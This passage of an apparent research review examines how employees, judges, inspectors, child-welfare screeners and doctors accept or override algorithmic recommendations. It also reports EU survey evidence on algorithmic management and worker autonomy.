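This does not show that companies should hide how their systems work. The experiment did not isolate the effect of understanding the model, because staff also knew that their colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model, which made them more willing to trust it. Laboratory results on explanations are also mixed. High acceptance of a model that nobody can question would not be reassuring if that model went wrong.

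A more limited kind of transparency, telling staff which inputs an algorithm uses, may be enough. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. Telling them which inputs it used helped them recognise when they had such information. A credit officer who knows that the score doesn't account for roadworks can adjust for them without understanding the rest of the model.

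### Habit, incentives and pressure

Zara's records show that staff can keep following an old rule after a company introduces a new system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the fashion chain's clearance sales from 2010 to 2013. Each week a system forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue. It had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. In the winter 2010 sales, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the stores followed its recommendations in only 61.0% of cases, and managers of franchise countries in 46.4%. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the managers' median decision was to cut it by 19.9%.

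Before the system arrived, managers had cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sales, and had merged price groups to have fewer prices to set. After it arrived, the same considerations predicted their overrides. In countries with company-owned stores, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock made an override 2.3% more likely, and each extra price group made one 6.8% more likely. Franchise managers, by contrast, overrode slightly less often when they had more price groups.

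Pay does not explain the overrides, because managers earned more when revenue was higher. The screen may have contributed, since it still prominently displayed the old figures on stock and speed of sales. The managers had considerable real authority, but many seem to have used it to continue a routine rather than to judge each case.

The evidence that Zara's managers were wrong to override the recommendations is less direct than the evidence from the car-parts retailer. It comes from the pilot and from a tendency for countries with higher adherence to earn more, and Zara did not block overrides at random. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that the adherence rate is also ambiguous, because a manager who set the recommended price may already have had it in mind.

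Incentives mattered more at the large retailer where managers had improved some forecasts. There, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that overrides could do harm when people with other interests put pressure on managers. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests that firms limit the influence of such people or change their contracts. For example, a supplier that sells on consignment gets paid only when the goods sell, so it has less reason to press for a large order. An override made under pressure is poor evidence of professional autonomy because the manager has replaced the system's recommendation with somebody else's.

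Staff can also feel pressure from what their colleagues do. In another field experiment described in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a ride-hailing platform that recommended where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it contradicted their own experience of a place or if they could see other drivers ignoring it. Copying other drivers is not necessarily a mistake, since their choices may contain useful information. But if staff copy one another, a hundred overrides may reflect the judgement of only a few people.

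### Defending a craft

The studies so far judge overrides by the company's own goals, such as profit or length of service. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) shows why staff may not accept that standard. It draws on almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and on interviews with staff. The workers overrode forecasts deliberately. Sometimes they had information the AI lacked, including things they could perceive on the spot. They also acted on values that are central to baking as a craft but conflict with economic efficiency.

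Suppose a baker makes one more tray of rolls than the system recommends because she thinks a good bakery should never have half-empty shelves in the afternoon. If the rolls go to waste, the log shows a forecasting error. But she may have predicted demand accurately and disagreed with the company about what the bakery is for. Better data would not resolve that disagreement. The company can decide that waste matters more, but it would be restricting her professional autonomy rather than correcting a mistake. The log looks the same in both cases, so the company would have to ask staff for their reasons to tell a disagreement from an error.

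### What companies did about overrides

Zara left its managers free to set prices but changed what its recommendation system showed them. In 2011 the system began to display the revenue measure it was trying to maximise, which made no clear difference to managers' adherence to its recommendations. In 2012 Zara added each manager's own result from the same week of the previous year for comparison. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of company-owned stores.

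Adherence rose most among the least adherent quarter of franchise managers, by 15.3 points, and fell by 4.7 points among the most adherent quarter. Some of this could be ordinary fluctuation, since people with extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. The revenue measure also improved between 2010 and 2013, but Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so nobody can say how much of this came from the new display. Still, managers kept all their discretion, which makes the change an attractive first step for other companies.

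Limits on overrides are more intrusive. Hoffman and colleagues suggest restricting managers who make many exceptions, giving managers more feedback on the people they hire, or linking pay more closely to performance. They warn that restrictions could demoralise managers and would hurt firms whose managers have valuable information. Huelden and colleagues propose blocking only the overrides that Zalando's forecast ranks as poor. Their experiments suggest that this would be more profitable than accepting or blocking every change. Managers could still propose any discount, but software would determine which took effect.

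Such a filter is limited as a form of human oversight because it uses a forecast to decide when people may overrule a price that also came from a forecast. If the forecasts miss a trend, the filter may reject overrides that would have corrected the error. A company could guard against this by accepting a random sample of the overrides the filter would reject and checking how they turn out.

Staff can also contribute before the system makes its recommendation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also describes a later field experiment at a US car-parts chain, in which Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff adjust the information that went into the forecasts. Profits rose by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains on products that had high margins, had little sales history or came from large suppliers. This arrangement gives staff some control over the method but less over the conclusion.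 It suits people who know facts that the algorithm lacks, but it would not help someone who thinks the algorithm was given the wrong goal.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also describes an experiment by Krakowski and colleagues (2025) at a multinational pharmaceutical company. The company adapted how its salespeople used AI to their different ways of thinking, varying work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives. Sales performance improved when the arrangement suited the person. Without this tailoring, it could fall below what salespeople had achieved before, apparently because they were unsure of their role, faced conflicting demands or did not use the AI. The reported gain reflects all four changes together, so it does not show how much decision-making authority alone contributed. It does suggest that one override policy for all staff could help some and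 hinder others.

Amazon appears to be moving towards stricter control. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents and messages about software that recommends where warehouse managers should place workers. One tool rechecks staffing every few minutes, and Amazon projected in the documents that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. But managers kept overriding the recommendations, and some found loopholes that let them add staff hours, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

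The managers' reasons were mixed. A Chinese account of the report, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), describes complaints that the software overreacted to brief drops in parcel numbers, took people away from urgent work and ignored differences in workers' abilities. In these complaints, managers claimed to have information that the software lacked. Some managers also wanted to keep more workers in their own area to protect its output, which could harm the warehouse as a whole. Amazon's documents mention managers who hid surplus hours by editing time records.

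According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour. It began to track overrides more closely and planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software, with "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. During an early attempt at enforcement, one manager asked Amazon to turn it off at once, and a product manager suspended it within minutes. Amazon disputes the report's premise. A spokesperson said managers still make the final staffing decisions, the company is testing the software in only a few US warehouses, and the messages came from a handful of managers and do not reflect the current system.

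According to one internal document, Amazon could not properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, but the car-parts retailer solved the same problem by ignoring overrides in only some of its stores. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with those of other shifts, which would also show when managers make better decisions than the algorithm. Instead, its documents list fewer manual interventions as a measure of success for 2026. One manager complained that the automated staffing changes left parcels circulating instead of being processed the first time. Enforcing those changes would improve Amazon's measure of success without fixing this problem.

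## Records from courts, public services and hospitals

A company can order its managers to follow software, but judges, inspectors, social workers and doctors usually have a stronger claim to decide for themselves than managers do. Many of them still made the final decision after courts, agencies and hospitals introduced scores or image-recognition software. Most of the systems in this section are simple statistical models from before 2025.

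### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases handled by 62 judges in a large city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system used facts such as age, criminal record and current charges to score each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16%, but judges could overrule it for any reason. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, and of those it recommended detaining, 54% went free.

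The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest. This gives researchers a clear standard, but they cannot see what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could get around this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for all defendants. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% and so estimated the rate for everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges did not count as less accurate merely for being more lenient.

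About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing the same number of defendants to detain at random. These shares describe the judges as a group, because the data on each judge are too noisy to rank individuals reliably.

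The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. This implies a rate of about 9% for the detained defendants, which would have made them safer to release than the people the judges let out. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the detained defendants could also have been somewhat riskier.

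The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and had similar experience and political affiliations. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups also used the facts in the algorithm's score in much the same way. They differed in how they used details in the defendant's file that the algorithm ignored, such as an address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, which predicted little, and less weight to warnings such as a threat to a witness, which predicted more. In a survey, the weaker judges rated race as more important than the better judges did, and put less emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money.

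Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges as suggestive because it covers only 62 judges. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer, and it held when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. A cap on how often judges can override the algorithm would be a poor remedy because it would restrict the best judges as much as the worst.

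### Elections and blame

Public scrutiny can make judges follow algorithmic recommendations more often without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little.

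Recommendations can also protect judges from blame. In Kentucky, the economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges were not simply learning more about the defendants. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake when the recommendation was lenient. If so, lenient recommendations may give judges more freedom in practice, because they can release defendants they would otherwise have been afraid to release.

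*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities in release.

### Inspectors who kept to their own lists

Restaurant inspectors have discretion over which kitchens to visit. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a pilot in which a large American city tried to guide that choice, in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. The details here come from the 2022 draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

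In February and March 2016, the city's inspectors listed restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city then added the restaurants that two algorithms ranked highest and shuffled the list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors knew that the city had used data to choose the additions, but not that an algorithm had ranked them.

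Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, on a scale that gives 1 point for a minor defect and 5 for a serious risk of food poisoning. Restaurants that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the sophisticated one. But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly and fewer than 30% of those that only an algorithm had ranked highly.

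Inspectors most often cited distance as their reason for departing from the recommendations, but a restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they visited next. Their choices were also not clearly better at catching overdue inspections or serious violations. They favoured older businesses, and there is weaker evidence that they favoured chains and seafood restaurants, so they may have been following their own rules of thumb. The published version accepts that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve the department's other goals, but still finds no improvement in outcomes.

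This evidence is weaker than the evidence on judges. Inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and what they would have found in the others is unknown. If they visited the dirtiest of the restaurants the algorithms chose, the results overstate how well the algorithms performed. The city also asked inspectors where they planned to go rather than where they expected the most violations. A restaurant's past violations partly reflect how strict its previous inspectors were, so an algorithm could keep sending inspectors back to restaurants that were no dirtier than others but had been inspected more strictly.

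### Call screeners who made up for faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, using county data such as records of earlier referrals, benefits and criminal justice. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be placed in care, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

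The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, including zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how screeners had handled the reports.

The screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards, which suggests they were using it. They departed from it most clearly when it underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results suggest they were right to do so, as the county provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated reports they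 investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They corrected for these only among the highest scores, where they sometimes needed approval to disagree. The tool flagged some reports as requiring approval to drop, and screeners investigated 66% of these. They were more willing to override the flag when it was a mistake, but still investigated 57% of those reports.

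The screeners had information that the score lacked, because they had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records themselves. The tool might score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none, but the screener could still see the referrals on file. The screeners had also learned to interpret these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed only a score, not the data behind it. Displaying the data might have exposed the fault, or it might have led screeners to trust a wrong summary instead of opening the file.

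This is some of the best evidence that human oversight can work, but it covers only one kind of error. The screeners may have formed their own view of the family without noticing that the score was wrong, and that view may have agreed with the correct score because both relied on the same records. Their view would not help if the records themselves were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mainly against the corrected score and the county's later decisions, rather than against what happened to the children. Although the screeners made up for the fault in many individual cases, they do not seem to have identified it.

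### Officials who rarely disagreed

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result. *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that they questioned fewer than one result in 100 because they lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their superiors and believed the process was objective. These reasons would have discouraged clerks from challenging a bad result as much as a good one.

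Supervisors can also stop staff from using their discretion. *Risk assessment as policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though these had become much more common. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

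### Why overrides helped in one place and not in others

The working conditions of the three American groups with detailed records differed in several ways.

| Staff | Time | Information beyond the recommendation | Barrier to overriding | What later events reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Hearings usually last under five minutes, and judges generally decide beforehand | A file with personal details and an officer's warnings | None | Misconduct by people they released, though another judge usually handles the new case |
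| Restaurant inspectors | Enough for about 40% of required inspections | Their own experience of restaurants and routes | None | Violations in the restaurants they visit |
| Call screeners | Enough to look up a family's records | The call and the county's files | A supervisor's approval, for the highest predicted risks | Whether the families they refer for investigation receive services |

Barriers to overriding do not explain the results by themselves. Judges and inspectors faced no such barrier and often overrode badly, while screeners overrode well despite sometimes needing approval. Having to explain a decision to a supervisor may have helped the screeners, though De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this. The immigration officers' supervisors had the opposite effect. The outcome probably depends on whether a supervisor will accept a good reason for disagreeing.

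Having relevant information seems to matter more. All three groups knew things the algorithm did not, but only the screeners' extra information was directly relevant to the tool's mistakes. The screeners also had time to look at it, whereas the Polish clerks reportedly did not. Feedback is a less likely explanation because all three groups learned little or nothing about the cases they had turned away.

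The studies also used different tests, so their results are compatible. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what screeners did when an algorithm was faulty. The screeners might have done worse than a working algorithm in ordinary cases, and the judges might have noticed if their scores had suddenly gone wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight is unlikely to protect the public because people are bad at judging when to override. The bail study supports this claim for everyday decisions, but the Allegheny County study shows why an agency might still want people who can work without the score.

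### Endoscopists working without AI

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would be as good as earlier hires at catching its errors. Experienced staff could also lose this skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

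Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, carried out both sets.

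| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it, but no more often than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

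Other changes could also explain the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This could have changed the mix of patients, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that doctors may have been tired or short of time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the best check on whether they were rushing.

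The rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could be due to chance. It fell most at the centres where it had started highest, and some of that may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but the study was too small to rule that out.

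Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when the software is off.

A Norwegian trial gives this explanation some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients,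 neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether when researchers tested them without it, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors go back to working alone. The trial is not conclusive, since it used different software and did not count smaller growths, and some of the less experienced doctors carried out few examinations in the last phase. A moderate decline is also within its margins of error.

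Learning with AI may have different effects from adopting it late in a career. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference.

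A temporary decline would still matter to a hospital that relies on its doctors as a backup. If the software suddenly fails, the doctors on duty will be like the Polish doctors, who had been using AI until very recently. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, they will not have had weeks or months to get used to working without it.

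## Surveys of workers on autonomy under AI

Decision logs cover only jobs in which software makes a recommendation that someone can accept or reject. Surveys can also cover workers whose shifts, tasks or pace of work are set by a program, and can measure how free they feel to do the job their own way. The largest such survey is AIM-WORK, designed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and carried out by the polling company Ipsos in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) describes the method and first results. Researchers at the centre followed this with three working papers in 2026.

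### How AIM-WORK measured autonomy

Ipsos interviewed 70,316 people of working age by calling randomly generated mobile numbers. Some had no job, and the main results exclude the self-employed, so the findings are based on fewer answers (37,269 in one of the main calculations).

To measure autonomy, interviewers asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they could decide the order of their tasks, the methods they used and the speed of their work. The statement about order concerns what the first section called control over attention, and the one about methods concerns control over method. None of the three concerns the conclusion, so AIM-WORK measures freedom in carrying out the work rather than real authority over what is decided. A credit officer who chooses when to open the bakery's file, which accounts to ask for and how long to spend on them would get the top rating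 for autonomy, even if she had followed the credit score in every case that year.

The answers are also workers' own impressions, and the Commission's hiring and lending experiment suggested that people can misjudge how far they rely on AI. They can probably judge better whether they choose the order of their own tasks. The same person also reported both the software used at work and their freedom in the job. Somebody who dislikes the job may notice more of the software and report less freedom, which would create a link between the two even if the software had no effect.

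### How common algorithmic management is

Interviewers asked about eight practices, which fall into two types. Algorithmic direction determines when people work, what they do or how they do it, while algorithmic evaluation scores or rewards them.

| Practice | Type | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|---|
| Software sets shifts or rotas | Direction | 24% |
| Software assigns tasks | Direction | 21% |
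| Workers must follow automated instructions | Direction | 10% |
| Software sets the pace of work | Direction | 5% |
| Software awards points or prizes | Evaluation | 13% |
| Software ranks workers against colleagues | Evaluation | 12% |
| Software can cancel shifts after a low rating | Evaluation | 7% |
| Customer ratings determine who gets work | Evaluation | 4% |

Monitoring is more widespread. Employers digitally record the working hours of 37% of workers and the entry, exit or movements of 36%, and use cameras to watch 14%.

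Much of this software may contain no AI. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy brief on the survey, uses a definition that covers both rotas that follow a fixed rule and rotas from a machine-learning model. A worker who receives a rota on a phone may not know which kind it is, or whether a manager drew it up. The survey therefore provides evidence about management by software but cannot isolate AI's role.

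Other estimates of the prevalence of algorithmic management are much higher. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) estimates that 42.3% of workers are exposed to it and that this could rise to 55.5% in the medium term. These figures cover algorithmic management as a whole, whereas AIM-WORK reports each practice separately. Definitions also differ. The OECD's survey of managers found algorithmic management in 79% of firms across four European countries, but it counted basic monitoring tools.

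People who work through online platforms are the most heavily managed group. The EU agency Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed such workers in 15 EU countries and found that 43% were subject to comprehensive control systems, which combine intensive surveillance, game-like incentives and restricted autonomy. All three rarely occur together in ordinary employment.

### The link with lower autonomy

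Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguished four kinds of software control: algorithmic direction, algorithmic evaluation, physical monitoring (for example, by camera or vehicle tracker) and activity monitoring (for example, of computer use, calls and emails). They grouped workers by the kinds of control each faced and compared the groups' autonomy scores. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between workers. The last column adjusts for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, income, length of service, union representation, firm size and country of birth.

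| Group | Share of workers | Difference in autonomy | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 6% | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Digital tools, little or no software control | 33% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Other combinations of software control | 42% | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation | 9% | −0.08 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Physical monitoring and algorithmic direction | 7% | −0.14 | −0.11 |
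| All four kinds | 2% | −0.32 | −0.30 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.30 means that a worker picked at random from those under all four kinds of control would have more autonomy than a similar worker from the comparison group about 41% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. For physical monitoring with algorithmic direction, the figure is about 47%.

These differences are modest. The software-control groups in the table account for only 0.4% of the variation in autonomy scores, and adding all the adjustment factors raises this only to 3.4%. The true gaps may be somewhat larger. The comparison group appears to include people who face one kind of control, since only 23% of workers use digital tools and face none of the four kinds. The researchers also left the monitoring of working hours out of the classification because it is so common.

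Before adjustment, workers under all four kinds of control earned about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group. This gap disappeared after adjustment, so it came from differences in the jobs and people involved. The gap in autonomy barely changed, which makes it harder to attribute to differences between jobs.

It is still possible, because the adjustment used broad occupational groups. Bank tellers and hotel receptionists both count as clerks, although a bank may have left its tellers little freedom long before it bought any software. Employers may also find it easiest to automate instructions in jobs that already follow a fixed procedure, in which case low autonomy would lead to the software rather than result from it. Workers with no digital tools report low autonomy as well, so software is clearly not the only reason for it. AIM-WORK interviewed each person once and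 cannot show whether autonomy fell after a system arrived. A survey of the same workers before and after their employer introduced a system would be much better evidence.

### Instructions, pace and physical tracking

*Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe. Evidence from the AIM-WORK Survey* (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) is the first of the working papers to cover individual practices. Workers under algorithmic management generally reported less autonomy, less chance to take breaks and more stress. The link with autonomy was strongest where software directed how people did their tasks or how fast they worked.

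These practices are among the rarer ones, with 10% of workers required to follow automated instructions and 5% having their pace set by software. The most common practice, automatic rotas, mainly affects when people work, which none of the three statements about autonomy covers. A hospital can use software to draw up rotas without affecting its doctors' clinical judgement. However, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that physiotherapy technicians and assistants were about as subject to algorithmic direction as train drivers, with software assigning their tasks and giving them instructions as well as setting their hours.

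Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also found that the effects tend to add up when workers face several practices at once. The earlier figures are consistent with this. After adjustment, the gap in autonomy was 0.03 for activity monitoring with algorithmic evaluation and 0.11 for physical monitoring with algorithmic direction. Workers who faced both pairs had a gap of 0.30, more than twice the sum. One possible reason is that each practice makes the others harder to evade. A driver can more easily ignore an instruction if nobody is tracking the vehicle, or take a longer route if no ranking depends on delivery times. But jobs that combine all four kinds of control are unusual, and may differ from other jobs in ways the survey did not measure.

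In a separate working paper on digital monitoring, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers whose employers tracked them with cameras, wearable sensors or GPS reported less autonomy, more intense work and less flexible hours, whether or not software also managed them. Monitoring of computers, calls and other digital activity had modest or no links with job quality. They estimated these links with ordered logit models, which estimate how likely people are to choose each answer on a ranked scale.

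Tracking records work without directing it, so any effect on autonomy would have to come from workers changing their behaviour because they are being watched. For example, drivers who have to justify every detour may stop taking them. Here too, the type of job could be part of the explanation, since about 60% of heavy-lorry drivers have tracking systems in their vehicles, and many may have had fixed routes and delivery times even without tracking.

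The weaker results for activity monitoring are particularly relevant to professionals, because its combination with algorithmic evaluation is most common in finance and professional services. These results offer only limited reassurance. Loan officers whose bank records their computer use and ranks them by output might report as much autonomy as anyone else if they can still choose the order and method of their work, even when a credit score settles nearly every loan.

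### Why results differ between countries

EU averages hide sharp differences between member states in how software control relates to job quality. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) reports negative links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe and generally neutral results in Western countries. Its explanation is that labour-market institutions, such as employment law and worker representation, can prevent the harm.

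The amount of software does not explain the divide by itself, and the type of control may matter more. Software assigns tasks to 40% of workers in Poland and 30% in Spain, and sets shifts for 27% and 32% respectively. The two countries have the most algorithmic management in the EU after adjustment for differences in jobs, firms and digital tools. However, more than 20% of Polish workers face both physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, compared with 7% in the EU as a whole.

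Germany has relatively little of this combination despite its large manufacturing sector, where it is usually common. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils, which give German employees a say in how their workplace is run, may be the reason. They cite case studies in which councils limited monitoring and algorithmic management. This supports the argument about institutions, but a comparison of 27 countries cannot separate the effect of works councils from that of wages, management traditions or kinds of factories.

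Across the EU, people in workplaces with a union reported slightly more algorithmic management than similar people in workplaces without one, so worker representation does not seem to keep the software out. If unions protect autonomy, they probably do so by influencing how employers use the software. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveys unionised American workers about the terms on such tools in their contracts. Contract terms can be far more specific than a national institution. For example, a union could negotiate a rule that a supervisor must approve any pace that software sets, which would address one of the practices most closely linked with low autonomy. Members can report whether their employer follows such a rule, but a survey of union members alone cannot show whether they have more autonomy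 than workers without a contract.

### Using software and being directed by it

AIM-WORK also covered AI tools that workers use themselves, mostly chatbots. About 30% of workers had used one for their job in the previous year, most often for writing and translation. Most users said it made their work easier. The survey ended in January 2025, so these figures are nearly two years old.

Using AI is only weakly related to being managed by software. Workers who used computers, mobile devices and AI reported an average of 0.87 algorithmic management practices, the same as those who used computers and mobile devices without AI. Workers who used only mobile devices reported 1.62. The workers most closely managed through software are therefore often those who receive orders on a phone or handheld device, and relatively few of them use a chatbot. More than a third of white-collar workers use AI, compared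 with only 6% of workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers.

The difference is who controls the exchange. A credit officer who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the bakery decides whether to ask, what to ask for and whether to send the result. If a program instead sends her the bakery's file, allows 12 minutes for it and ranks her against colleagues, she makes none of those choices. The same language model could power both systems. *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, a research review from World Commerce Review, finds that AI tends to have worse effects on jobs when it prescribes what workers do than when it supports them.

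This distinction helps to explain why earlier surveys were more positive. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them thought that new technologies such as robots and AI could benefit their autonomy than thought they could harm it. Both kinds of answer can be right, because people who think of a machine taking over a tedious task can reasonably expect more freedom, while people whose pace of work is already set by a machine can report less.

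The AIM-WORK results for self-employed people offer a rough check on whether software does less harm to people who choose it. Some self-employed people choose software to organise their own work, while clients or platforms impose it on others. Self-employed people under all four kinds of control reported autonomy only 0.03 standard deviations below the average for the self-employed, compared with 0.27 below average for employees under all four. This difference is consistent with the idea. But self-employed people under physical monitoring and algorithmic direction were 0.15 below average, and those with other combinations were 0.19 below. None of these figures adjusts for the type of work, so they are weak support for the idea.

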